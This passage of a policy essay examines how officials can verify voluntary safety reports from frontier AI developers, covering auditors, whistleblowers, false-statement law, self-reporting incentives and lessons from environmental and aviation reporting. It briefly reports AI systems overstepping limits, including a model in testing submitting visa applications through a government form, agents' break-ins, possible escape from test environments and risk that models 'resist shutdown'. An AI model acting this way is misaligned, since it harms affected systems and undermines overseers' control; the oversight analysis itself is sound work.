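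A developer can have a say in who audits it without controlling the auditor's fee. Each signatory could name five qualified evaluators it would trust, officials could pick one at random, and a common fund could pay for the work. A different evaluator would then repeat a sample of the tests. Officials would have to approve the lists, or a developer might name five lenient firms. Anthropic could start without the other signatories. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body in its governance structure, had the power to request an outside review of the August Risk Report but had not done so when the report appeared, according to thezvi.

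The Gujarat results may not carry over in full. The experiment changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeated readings. It is also easier to repeat a measurement of dust from a chimney than a judgment about whether a company's safeguards are "robust". Auditors of AI developers will need to make some specific, repeatable measurements, such as counting how many planted break-ins a monitor catches, or a second auditor won't be able to show that the first was wrong.

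### Employees who speak out

Employees may know that a report is false before any outsider has reason to suspect it. The people who told Kahn about the Superalignment team's shortage of chips revealed what an outside auditor would have needed compute records to find. But they had a lot to lose. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after her report.

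A single employee may also be mistaken, hold a grudge or see only part of a project, so officials should treat a tip as a reason to look for records. A public resignation attracts attention but may provide little that anyone can check. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI, but the timing doesn't establish that the warning caused them.

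Employees can help outside checkers without resigning or going to the press. Wijk and colleagues spoke with nine OpenAI researchers, who explained how the company had assembled the transcripts. An evaluator could hold such conversations without managers present and ask everyone the same questions, including whether anything important is missing from the developer's report. Officials could also ask a developer to show each confidential report to the staff whose work it describes before submitting it. Those employees would then know what their company had told the government, and any of them could correct it.

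## What happens to a developer that reports falsely, or that honestly reports bad news?

An employee who shows that a report to the government was false may also have shown that the developer broke the law, even though no law required the report. In the United States, a false report can lead to a criminal prosecution, a consumer-protection case, a lawsuit by investors or, in California, a civil penalty. Each covers only some of what developers volunteer.

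### False reports under American law

**Lying to officials.** Section 1001 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime to lie to the US government about a matter within its jurisdiction. The law covers voluntary and confidential reports, and the speaker doesn't have to be under oath. A prosecutor must prove that the statement was false and material, meaning capable of influencing an official decision, and that the speaker knew it was false and knew that lying was unlawful. An individual faces up to five years in prison. A company faces a fine of up to $500,000 or twice the gain or loss from the offence, whichever is greater.

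The law is much weaker on omissions, because concealing a fact is a crime only for someone with a legal duty to disclose it. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), a federal appeals court held that telling officials some of the facts does not by itself create a duty to tell them the rest. A developer that reports four of its six incidents, without claiming that there were only four, has therefore probably committed no crime. Officials can change this by asking whether the list is complete, because a knowingly false "yes" would fall under the law on false statements.

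It is hard to prove what a large company knew, because staff who notice something may not tell others why it matters, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The law also covers only some statements to Congress, mainly those made in administrative matters or in inquiries by committees and other official bodies. It probably did not cover Anthropic's reply to 22 individual House Democrats, and it does not cover reports to the British government.

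**Misleading customers.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that would affect their choices. It doesn't have to prove intent, so an honest mistake can count. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order to change the practice. A company that breaks the order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation. In 2011, Facebook settled charges over broken privacy promises without a fine, but in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

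A confidential report to officials doesn't mislead customers, so this ban wouldn't normally cover it. The report could still be evidence that a company misled customers elsewhere, for example if it told officials that a safeguard was failing while advertising that safeguard as reliable.

A developer that misleads investors can be sued or prosecuted. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue over a materially false or misleading statement in the registration document without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can recover their losses up to the offering price, so Anthropic could in theory owe up to the $81 billion it raised. For other public statements, such as Amodei's essay about the training delay, investors must prove intent or recklessness. Wilful fraud carries up to 20 years in prison for an individual and a fine of up to $25 million for a company. The ban on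 fraud also covers private share sales, so it is relevant to OpenAI's fundraising.

The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence doesn't violate the main anti-fraud rule, but a half-truth can. A company that publishes a reassuring test result and withholds a worse one on the same question therefore takes a bigger legal risk than one that publishes neither.

Nearly a third of Anthropic's 335-page filing is about risks, including that its models could "resist shutdown", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Such warnings hurt a company less than they seem to, because investors who have read a warning find it harder to sue. An official can learn more from specific facts in the filing, such as the training delay.

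California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. It also prohibits developers with annual revenue above $500 million from misstating whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The prohibition isn't limited to public statements, so it appears to cover confidential reports too. It also covers misleading statements that are literally true, which section 1001 of the federal criminal code may not.

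The penalty is small, though. The maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it, and only from the larger developers. Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, or about $1 million every eight minutes. If California had a 10 percent chance of detecting a lie, the deterrence inequality implies one penalty would deter only lies worth up to $100,000 to the developer. The chance may well be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

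The definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow, covering only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A false figure for safety spending might count as a statement about managing that risk, but a false figure for compute probably wouldn't.

| Law | Highest penalty | Confidential reports | Promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1001 | Five years in prison; for a company, $500,000 or twice the gain or loss | Yes, if made to the US government | If the speaker never meant to keep them |
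| FTC Act | Usually an order, then over $50,000 per violation | Only as evidence | If public and likely to affect customers' choices |
| Securities law | Investors' losses; for wilful fraud, 20 years in prison and $25 million | Only as evidence | Mostly if insincere or presented misleadingly |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Apparently | Those in a large developer's safety framework |

Unlike the federal laws, SB 53 lets the state penalise a large developer for failing to follow its own framework, even if the developer was sincere when it wrote the framework. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes this as an attempt to turn years of voluntary commitments into public accountability. A company can still change its framework, but it must publish the new version and explain the change.

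None of these laws does much about vague claims. American courts usually treat a statement such as "we take safety seriously" as puffery, a boast that no reasonable person would rely on. A developer's lawyers therefore have a reason to prefer vague statements to specific figures. Officials can give a company some credit for volunteering a precise figure, because it has accepted a legal risk that its vaguer rivals avoided.

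### Can the FTC enforce the White House Accord?

The FTC began looking into possible deception by AI companies before the White House Accord. According to an unnamed source in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026), on 14 October 2026 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic each a demand of more than 50 pages for documents about security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. It can use the documents to compare what a company told customers about an incident with what its staff wrote at the time.

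Some commentators think the FTC could also enforce the Accord. As the Cato Institute explains the argument, the companies made their commitments in public, so the FTC could punish them for breaking those commitments. This is plausible, and the FTC has long treated broken privacy promises the same way. But the agency would have to identify what each company promised.

The Accord's wording makes that difficult. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, points out in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" set up the four layers of control. Government lawyers would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody can prove them false. The FTC would have more use for a later sentence, "each of our companies are committed to doing this",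 quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

Even then, the FTC would have to decide whether a company's internal controls were "robust", and the Cato Institute notes that the Accord doesn't say how to judge this. The 31 December deadline for hiring an external auditor is more useful. If a company falsely claims to have met it, the FTC would still need to show that the claim could affect customers' decisions, which seems likely for a bank choosing a model to handle its clients' data. For a first offence, the company would probably get an order rather than a fine.

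### Europe's voluntary code and compulsory duties

Developers can choose whether to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains that the code is a way to show compliance with the AI Act and doesn't replace it. Even if it refuses to sign, a developer of the most advanced models must still assess and reduce the risks from those models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

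Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers for breaking these rules. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. A company with a turnover of €30 billion could be fined up to €900 million.

The Commission can also fine a developer for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a rule for some AI systems under which a company may ignore a "simple" request for information but can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. This rule is especially useful to officials who want honest voluntary reports, because it penalizes false answers without requiring companies to answer.

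The Commission's AI Office has already followed up on voluntary reports with formal requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and asked for more information about their models' break-ins. In November it asked again, wanting to know how many incidents had happened and which of them had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the office had received incident reports but had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). A company that leaves a known incident out of its answer now risks a fine.

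The AI Act may not cover everything that happens during testing. Some legal experts say that it applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official told journalists that the rules begin to apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. No court has settled the question, so reports about behaviour that stayed inside a test may be voluntary even in Europe.

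### What honesty can cost

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had processed none of them. The White House's AI task force responded by declaring that all AI companies must report such incidents and fix the problems. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation but did not name any penalties or say how it would enforce the rule.

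Curi reports that the task force was responding to what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems. The FTC's demands arrived less than a week after the company came forward. Anthropic's report didn't start the FTC's investigation, which began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*. But a rival with a similar incident in its records could easily conclude that reporting it would bring trouble.

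The people who receive reports also overlap with those who investigate companies. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson helps lead the task force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. A developer that sends the task force a candid account of a failure may be helping build a case against itself. NDTV Profit reports that the FTC is also expected to examine METR, which might make outside evaluators more cautious about what they write down.

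Kolt and colleagues warn that a company required to disclose the results of its safety tests may avoid rigorous testing. The same could happen with voluntary reports once officials come to expect them.

### A discount for coming forward

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) how officials can encourage confessions without making violations much more attractive. Suppose officials detect 20 percent of violations and fine each one 50. A company that stays silent about a violation pays an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10. If officials fine companies 9.9 for violations they report themselves, a company pays slightly less on average by reporting.

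With the discount, a company deciding whether to commit the violation compares its gain with a fine of 9.9 instead of an expected fine of 10, so deterrence is almost unchanged. For every 100 violations, officials would hear about all 100 instead of discovering 20, and would collect 990 in fines instead of 1,000. They would also save the cost of investigating companies that had already confessed.

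The model assumes that companies know when they have committed a violation, know the chance of detection, and trust officials to honour the discount. It also assumes that reporting has no other costs, which is the least realistic assumption for AI developers. Suppose that lawsuits cost the company another 15 whenever a violation becomes known, whether or not the company reported it.

| Situation | Average cost of silence | Cost of reporting, before any charge | Charge that would still bring a report |
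|---|---|---|---|
| No lawsuits | 10 | 0 | Below 10 |
| Lawsuits cost 15 | 13 | 15 | None |
| Confidentiality cuts a reporter's lawsuits to 2 | 13 | 2 | Below 11 |
| Lawsuits cost 15, but officials detect 40 percent of violations | 26 | 15 | Below 11 |

In the second row, the company would stay silent even if officials did not penalize it for what it reported. Officials could change its decision by protecting it from some of the lawsuits or by getting better at finding violations themselves.

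A company also has to know about an incident before it can report it. Virkkunen told journalists that AI companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. With a charge of 9.9, a company saves only 0.1 for each violation it finds and reports, too little to pay for a search of its records. A charge of 5 would give it more reason to search, but would also make a violation worth 7 profitable. Officials could instead keep the charge near 10 and set a higher fine for companies that made no serious effort to look.

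The model is hard to apply directly to many AI incidents, because they may break no law that carries a fixed fine. A near miss might carry no fine, and then the only deterrents to reporting it are embarrassment, extra scrutiny and possible lawsuits, which officials can't offset by discounting a fine.

### Making honest reports safer

A safe harbour is a promise of reduced or no penalties for those who report their own failures. Kolt and colleagues propose one, modelled on rules in environmental and financial regulation, that would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. They expect this to require regulation, and it probably does, because a promise from one agency would leave much of the risk in place. The FTC, for example, can't promise how California's attorney general, the European Commission or a private plaintiff will act.

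A broad safe harbour could shield developers from claims they should face, such as a claim for compensation from a company whose systems were damaged by a developer's agents. A narrower rule could prevent anyone from using the report itself as evidence, while letting them prove the same facts in other ways. The protection should also have a deadline and exclude false reports. Otherwise, a developer could wait until a journalist asked about an incident, report a milder version of it, and still be protected.

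SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, but officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, state agencies and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Federal law lets agencies refuse public requests for confidential business information. Neither rule would stop a court or a congressional committee from demanding the same facts from the company.

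Kolt and colleagues suggest removing a developer's name from the version of a report that goes to other companies, while letting qualified officials see the name. They acknowledge that readers may work out the name anyway. There are so few frontier developers that rivals could often guess it from a description of the test.

SB 53's new protections for employees who report serious dangers mainly cover staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a false compute figure would have to rely on more general laws. Securities law protects whistleblowers and can also pay them. If their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million, they can receive 10 to 30 percent of what the government collects. Such rewards make detection more likely, which gives a company a stronger reason to report the problem first.

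Another proposal from Kolt and colleagues is a refundable bond. Each developer would pay money in advance and get it back in stages for participating in good faith. The bond could be set up by contract, without a new law. It might suit Britain, which has no frontier AI law and whose officials can't rely on section 1001.

Suppose a developer posts a $1 billion bond and gets back $250 million a year. If officials have a 10 percent chance of detecting a lie, the bond deters lies worth up to $100 million in the first year but only $25 million in the fourth, when the developer's models are probably more valuable and more dangerous. Officials could fix this by asking for a new bond with each major model. The contract should also define bad faith narrowly, for instance as a knowingly false statement or a missed report. If a developer could lose its bond for reporting news that officials disliked,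 it would have a reason to hide bad news.

### What a voluntary report still adds

Several state laws now require developers to disclose some of the information they used to volunteer. New York's RAISE Act penalizes violations, including false statements in required reports, by up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Illinois' SB 315 adds an outside audit to a framework similar to California's. Even with all the required documents, however, an official will still lack a good deal of information.

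SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Some deception by a model also counts if it points to a greater catastrophic risk. Neither Anthropic's visa applications nor a break-in that hurt nobody would clearly qualify. Voluntary reports can cover these cases and near misses. They can also arrive sooner than mandatory ones, since California generally gives large developers 15 days to report an incident.

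SB 53 also gives officials little evidence that a developer is doing what its framework describes. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law has developers disclose what they intend to do but doesn't verify that they do it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is more hopeful, describing the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while empowering officials to verify their claims. But it says California will need to get better at evaluating AI systems and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. (Since working on the report, one member of the writing group has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California agency that receives the incident reports.) A developer could help by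 voluntarily attaching test records and job logs to a required report.

The state laws also don't require detailed accounts of compute or safety spending. Another gap is how companies use AI to develop new models. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making them disclose this (DiMolfetta 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). Anthropic already publishes an estimate of how much of this development work its models lead, which would be easier to interpret alongside comparable figures from its rivals.

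Congress might also weaken the state laws. Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes a draft House bill that would require independent audits and incident reports but block state laws on model development for three years. Senators have discussed blocking states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If either measure overrode SB 53's ban on false and misleading statements without replacing it, a developer could mislead officials with carefully chosen true statements at much less legal risk.

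## What has voluntary reporting to governments achieved in other industries?

For more than a decade, electric utilities in the United States gave the government true but selective information about greenhouse gases. A 1992 law created a registry at the Department of Energy where any organisation could report what it had done to cut its emissions. In the registry's first ten years, 417 organisations reported, according to the Federal Register's *Guidelines for Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting* (2006). About 71 percent of those reporting in the 1990s were electric utilities, and the cuts that organisations claimed for their whole operations rose from 78 million tonnes for 1994 to 178 million for 1998, according to official figures in *Testimony of Jay Hakes*. Meanwhile, the environmental group NRDC pointed out, the electric industry's carbon dioxide emissions grew by 20 percent between 1990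 and 1999.

Utilities are a good test of voluntary reporting because they must also tell a federal regulator how much fuel they burn, which lets others estimate their emissions without relying on the registry. Kim and Lyon (2011), in *Strategic environmental disclosure*, compared such estimates with the registry reports and found that participating utilities, taken together, reported reductions while their emissions rose. An earlier version of the work covered 550 reports over eight years, and in 323 of them (59 percent) the utility's emissions had gone up, according to the University of Michigan's *Power companies turn on the greenwash* (2007).

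Most of these utilities probably did not lie. The registry let them choose which gases to report and whether to report on the whole company or a single project. Suppose a utility has two plants that each emitted 10 million tonnes in 1990. It refits one, cutting its emissions to 8 million, and runs the other harder to meet growing demand, raising its emissions to 15 million. The utility can truthfully report a project that saved 2 million tonnes, even though its total emissions have risen by 3 million.

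A utility could also choose whether to measure its emissions against any year from 1987 to 1990, an average of those years, or an estimate of what it would have emitted if it had done nothing. If a utility emitted 21, 19, 22 and 20 million tonnes in those four years and emits 21 million now, it could pick the 22 and report a cut, even though it now emits more than its average for the period. Lyon said the problem was that companies were taking advantage of loose rules, "not that companies are lying".

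Kim and Lyon found that taking part had no significant effect on changes in a utility's carbon intensity, which is the carbon it emits for each unit of electricity. Participants could object that their emissions rose only because customers wanted more power, and that their projects kept the rise smaller than it would have been. The finding largely answers this objection, because if the projects had made a real difference, participants' carbon intensity should have fallen faster than that of other utilities.

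Non-participants' emissions fell, but these utilities tended to be smaller and faced less growth in demand, so comparing them with participants doesn't show that joining the registry raised a utility's emissions. It is also unclear why utilities joined. The 2007 account says that participants were more likely to be in states with many members of environmental groups. The published article found that pressure from such groups made a utility less likely to join, perhaps because the groups regarded the registry as greenwashing. The finding that reports and emissions moved in opposite directions doesn't depend on any of this, because it comes from comparing each utility's report with the fuel it burned.

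Some companies may have been reporting with a future law in mind. Lewis, writing for a free-market think tank, argues in *CEI Comments on DOE Proposal to Rescind Voluntary Greenhouse Gas Reporting Regulations* (2025) that credits for early reductions have no value unless a legal limit on emissions exists or seems likely. A company that holds such credits has a reason to lobby for the limit. AI developers could similarly be tempted to report high figures now if they expected a law to cap each company's compute at a fraction of what it had reported in earlier years.

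In 2006 the Department of Energy tightened its rules to make participants report reductions for the whole company, so they could no longer report only a favourable project. A ledger covering all of a developer's chips would prevent the same kind of selective reporting for compute. But companies can still disagree about what the whole company includes. *Reliability and Comparability of GHG Disclosures to the CDP* (Stanny, 2018) compared the emissions that large American utilities volunteered to a separate disclosure scheme with emissions they had to report by law. The voluntary figure should have been larger for every utility, but for some it was smaller. The companies had drawn their boundaries differently and used different accounting methods.

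The University of Michigan release says the only real solution is mandatory reporting with the same standards for everyone. The study didn't test that. It examined voluntary reporting with loose rules, and voluntary reporting with strict rules might have produced fewer but more useful reports. Its method is also hard to copy for AI, because burning a tonne of coal releases a fairly predictable amount of carbon dioxide, whereas a megawatt-hour of electricity can train a model, serve customers or run a safety experiment.

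### A pledge without penalties

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme asked companies to change how they managed pollution as well as report on it. American chemical companies created it in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Every member of the industry's main trade association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

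The codes described what companies should do but not what they should achieve. One called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but gave no amount, so a company could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association the result, signed by its chief executive. No outsider had to check it. One board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members who persistently ignored the codes, but *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, by King and Lenox, reports that it had not yet expelled anyone for this.

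King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical facilities, belonging to about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's releases by toxicity and compared the result with what they would expect from a facility of that size in that branch of the industry. A facility that released more than expected counted as dirty, even if it was small.

Companies that joined Responsible Care were already dirtier than their peers, which doesn't count against the programme, since the dirtiest companies had the most to learn. But members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members after joining. The industry improved faster after 1990, and its total releases fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved no faster than they had before. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have improved non-members' performance more than members', by drawing public attention to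 companies that hadn't joined.

The evidence that members did worse isn't conclusive. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them, as membership grew only from 130 to 160. King and Lenox were therefore more confident in the weaker conclusion that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement.

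They also note that members may have looked dirty in 1990 because they measured or reported their releases more carefully than others did. An official who ranks AI developers by the incidents they report could likewise penalise those that searched hardest for them.

The nuclear power industry's programme seems to have worked better. Its association, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspected plants itself and could turn to a government regulator with the power to close them. It twice gave the regulator its assessment of a plant, and the regulator then made its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox attribute some of the difference to this threat. They also note that fewer companies were involved and that regulation had reduced competition between them.

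Frontier AI developers are few, like nuclear operators, and compete hard, like chemical companies. Many of the safety frameworks they published after the Seoul summit describe procedures more than results, as the chemical codes did. The White House Accord goes further than the early Responsible Care program because it calls for an external auditor, but no regulator backs it. Chemical companies sent their self-assessments to their own association instead of a government, so their case is better evidence about pledges than about disclosure.

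By 2002 the industry had replaced Responsible Care's codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that third parties verified, according to the industry's reply in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King concluded in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes tend to combine outside pressure on members with impartial checks and a way to revise the rules. His work with Lenox helped Responsible Care to improve, according to a federal report he cites.

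### Checking reports against the air

King and Lenox relied on the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report the toxic chemicals they release. Unlike the reports in the other cases, these are compulsory. A manufacturer with at least ten full-time employees must report if it processes 25,000 pounds or uses more than 10,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year. But each factory supplies its own figures, so the inventory can show whether a legal duty to report is enough to make reports accurate.

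*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' emissions reports with readings from air monitors run by the US Environmental Protection Agency. Factories had reported large drops in emissions, but the monitors didn't always show a similar drop. This suggests that the reported drops overstated how much cleaner the air had become in some places. It doesn't prove that any particular factory lied, because a monitor also picks up pollution from other sources and its readings vary with the weather.

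For their other check, the authors looked at the first digits of the reported amounts. In many collections of naturally occurring numbers, small first digits are much more common than large ones. Under Benford's law, the share of numbers that begin with the digit d is

log₁₀(1 + 1/d),

which gives 30.1 percent for 1 and only 4.6 percent for 9. People who invent or guess numbers often don't reproduce this pattern. De Marchi and Hamilton expected factories' reports to follow it where the monitors' readings had a similar pattern. For two heavily regulated chemicals, lead and nitric acid, the reports did not. The authors concluded that factories were not reporting accurate estimates of their emissions of these two chemicals.

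The digit test would miss a factory that reported half of every true amount, because the halved figures would still follow Benford's law. Halving any number that begins with 2 or 3 produces one that begins with 1. Under the law, 17.6 percent of numbers begin with 2 and 12.5 percent begin with 3, which add up to the 30.1 percent expected to begin with 1. The other digits work out the same way. Air monitors would be more likely to expose this understatement, though they are poor at tracing it to one factory.

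Reports can also improve. In *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*, Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) returned to lead emissions, using a similar digit test and a regulatory experiment. They found evidence that factories' figures had become more accurate, although they describe the result as a puzzle.

Officials could apply a digit test to a developer's job logs, which contain thousands of entries, but not to a report with only six totals. An odd pattern in the logs would only be a reason to look more closely, since chip-hours may not follow Benford's law when many jobs have standard lengths. A power meter that the developer doesn't control is more like an air monitor than a digit test is.

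The inventory's inaccuracies also make the findings on Responsible Care less certain. If non-members were more likely to exaggerate their reductions, members' improvement would look slower by comparison than it really was. King and Lenox couldn't rule this out because they didn't have air monitors at all 3,606 facilities they studied.

### Who confesses, and what happens next

Since 1995, the EPA has reduced or waived penalties under its Audit Policy for companies that find their own violations of environmental law through systematic checks, report them within 21 days, and usually correct them within 60. The EPA also gives a loose assurance that it won't refer the case for criminal prosecution. The policy doesn't cover repeated violations or those that caused serious harm, and the company must come forward before a regulator would probably have found the problem. Between 1997 and 2003, nearly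 3,500 facilities used the policy to report violations ranging from missing paperwork to a lack of legally required pollution controls.

Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, treat a confession as a costly signal. The company has to pay for regular audits and risks attracting an inspector's attention, which should worry a company with more to hide. They asked whether facilities that confessed went on to behave better. Facilities that had recently faced more scrutiny were more likely to confess, so simply comparing those that confessed with all the others would have been misleading.

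They therefore matched each facility that had confessed with others that hadn't but were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the previous two years. This gave them 688 facilities that had confessed and 19,298 that hadn't. They measured conduct by accidental and other unusual releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, at the facilities that had to report them.

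| Change after confessing, compared with matched facilities | All | Clean record | Past violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual toxic releases per year | −20% | −23% | −7%, which may be chance |
| Inspections per year | −17% | −23% | No clear change |

A facility counted as having a clean record if regulators hadn't cited it for a violation or taken action against it in the year it reported its own violation or the two years before. Across all facilities, the 20 percent drop meant about 0.35 fewer releases a year, from an average of 1.7. The contrast between the last two columns is uncertain, because a gap in releases this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time even if a facility's record made no difference.

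Companies with good and bad records both reported their own violations, so a report alone didn't show which kind of company had sent it. Officials could learn more by also considering the company's record, and inspectors seem to have done so. Some EPA staff said that a company reporting its own violations made them suspicious, and a former EPA lawyer called it a "red flag". Yet facilities with clean records received fewer inspections after reporting, while those with past violations received about as many as before.

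Toffel and Short (2011) reached a more favourable conclusion in the published version of their work. They found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to policing themselves improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that the lighter enforcement they received was justified.

However, the facilities themselves reported the figures for toxic releases, which come from the same inventory that de Marchi and Hamilton tested. A facility with fewer inspections has less reason to fear that someone will notice an unreported spill, so some of the apparent improvement could be a decline in reporting. The figures could also understate the improvement, since a facility that audits itself more carefully may notice and report spills it used to miss.

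In the study, confessing and non-confessing facilities had similar trends in releases over the two years before the confession, which makes the comparison more convincing. But a new manager at a confessing facility might have both started the audits and replaced the old tanks, in which case releases would have fallen even without the Audit Policy. That possibility matters if an official wants to know whether leniency makes companies safer, but much less if the official only wants to know which companies to inspect, because then a confession needs only to predict better conduct.

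The EPA has not always checked that companies reporting their own violations qualified for leniency. In June 2022 its inspector general found that the agency lacked adequate controls over how it screened online disclosures, according to Kirkland's *EPA to Increase Review of Voluntary Self-Disclosures of Violations*. If nobody reads these reports closely, a company can get leniency for a violation that was more serious than it admitted.

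The amount of leniency may matter too. The Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship's *Allowing companies limited privilege for self reporting emission* (2013) summarises a study that compared the effects of reduced penalties and full immunity on manufacturing firms. Reduced penalties lowered pollution and the number of inspections, while immunity generally raised both. The theory of self-reporting would predict this, since a company that can report a violation without being penalised has less reason to avoid committing it.

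Officials applying these results to AI would have few records to work with. The EPA had years of inspection records from thousands of sites, but most frontier developers have only a few years of incident reports, and nobody inspected them regularly during that time. The EPA's policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm. A similar rule for AI would leave out the incidents that officials most need to hear about, unless some other law required developers to report them.

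### Pilots who report their own mistakes

The Aviation Safety Reporting System collects reports from individuals instead of companies. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew and mechanics in the United States use it to describe mistakes and near misses. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, launched it in 1975, but people were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976, the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over receiving the reports.

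NASA's staff read each report, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove names before adding it to a public database. If a pilot files within ten days, the FAA will generally not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence for an unintentional violation. The agency can still record the violation if it learns of it another way. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents, deliberate violations, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

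This arrangement works well for finding hazards because a single detailed report can be enough. If one pilot reports turning onto the wrong runway because a sign was confusing, someone can check the sign, and it matters little how many other pilots made the same mistake and said nothing. Several people also often see the same event, so a controller may report an embarrassing detail that a pilot leaves out.

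The same reports don't reliably show how often something happens. Suppose pilots at an airport have 1,000 near misses in one year and report 20 percent of them, or 200. The next year they have 800 and report 30 percent, or 240. Reports have risen by a fifth even though near misses have fallen by a fifth. The immunity makes the reports harder to interpret, because it gives pilots a stronger reason to file when they think an inspector may have noticed their mistake than when nobody saw it.

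It is also unclear how much safer the system has made flying. In a 2004 report quoted by Toffel and Short, government auditors found that the FAA and NASA had "no formal national evaluation program" to measure its overall effectiveness. Airlines have become far safer since 1976, but engines, cockpit instruments and training have also improved in that time.

An AI version could let engineers send accounts of near misses to a body with no power to punish them or their employer. That would help when staff notice a warning sign that never reaches their managers, as happened at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. But removing names would protect engineers less than it protects pilots, because there are so few frontier developers. Pilots also mainly fear losing their licences, which the FAA can promise not to take away, whereas engineers may fear losing their jobs, which a regulator could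 not prevent by promising to overlook a violation.

### Sharing signs of an attack

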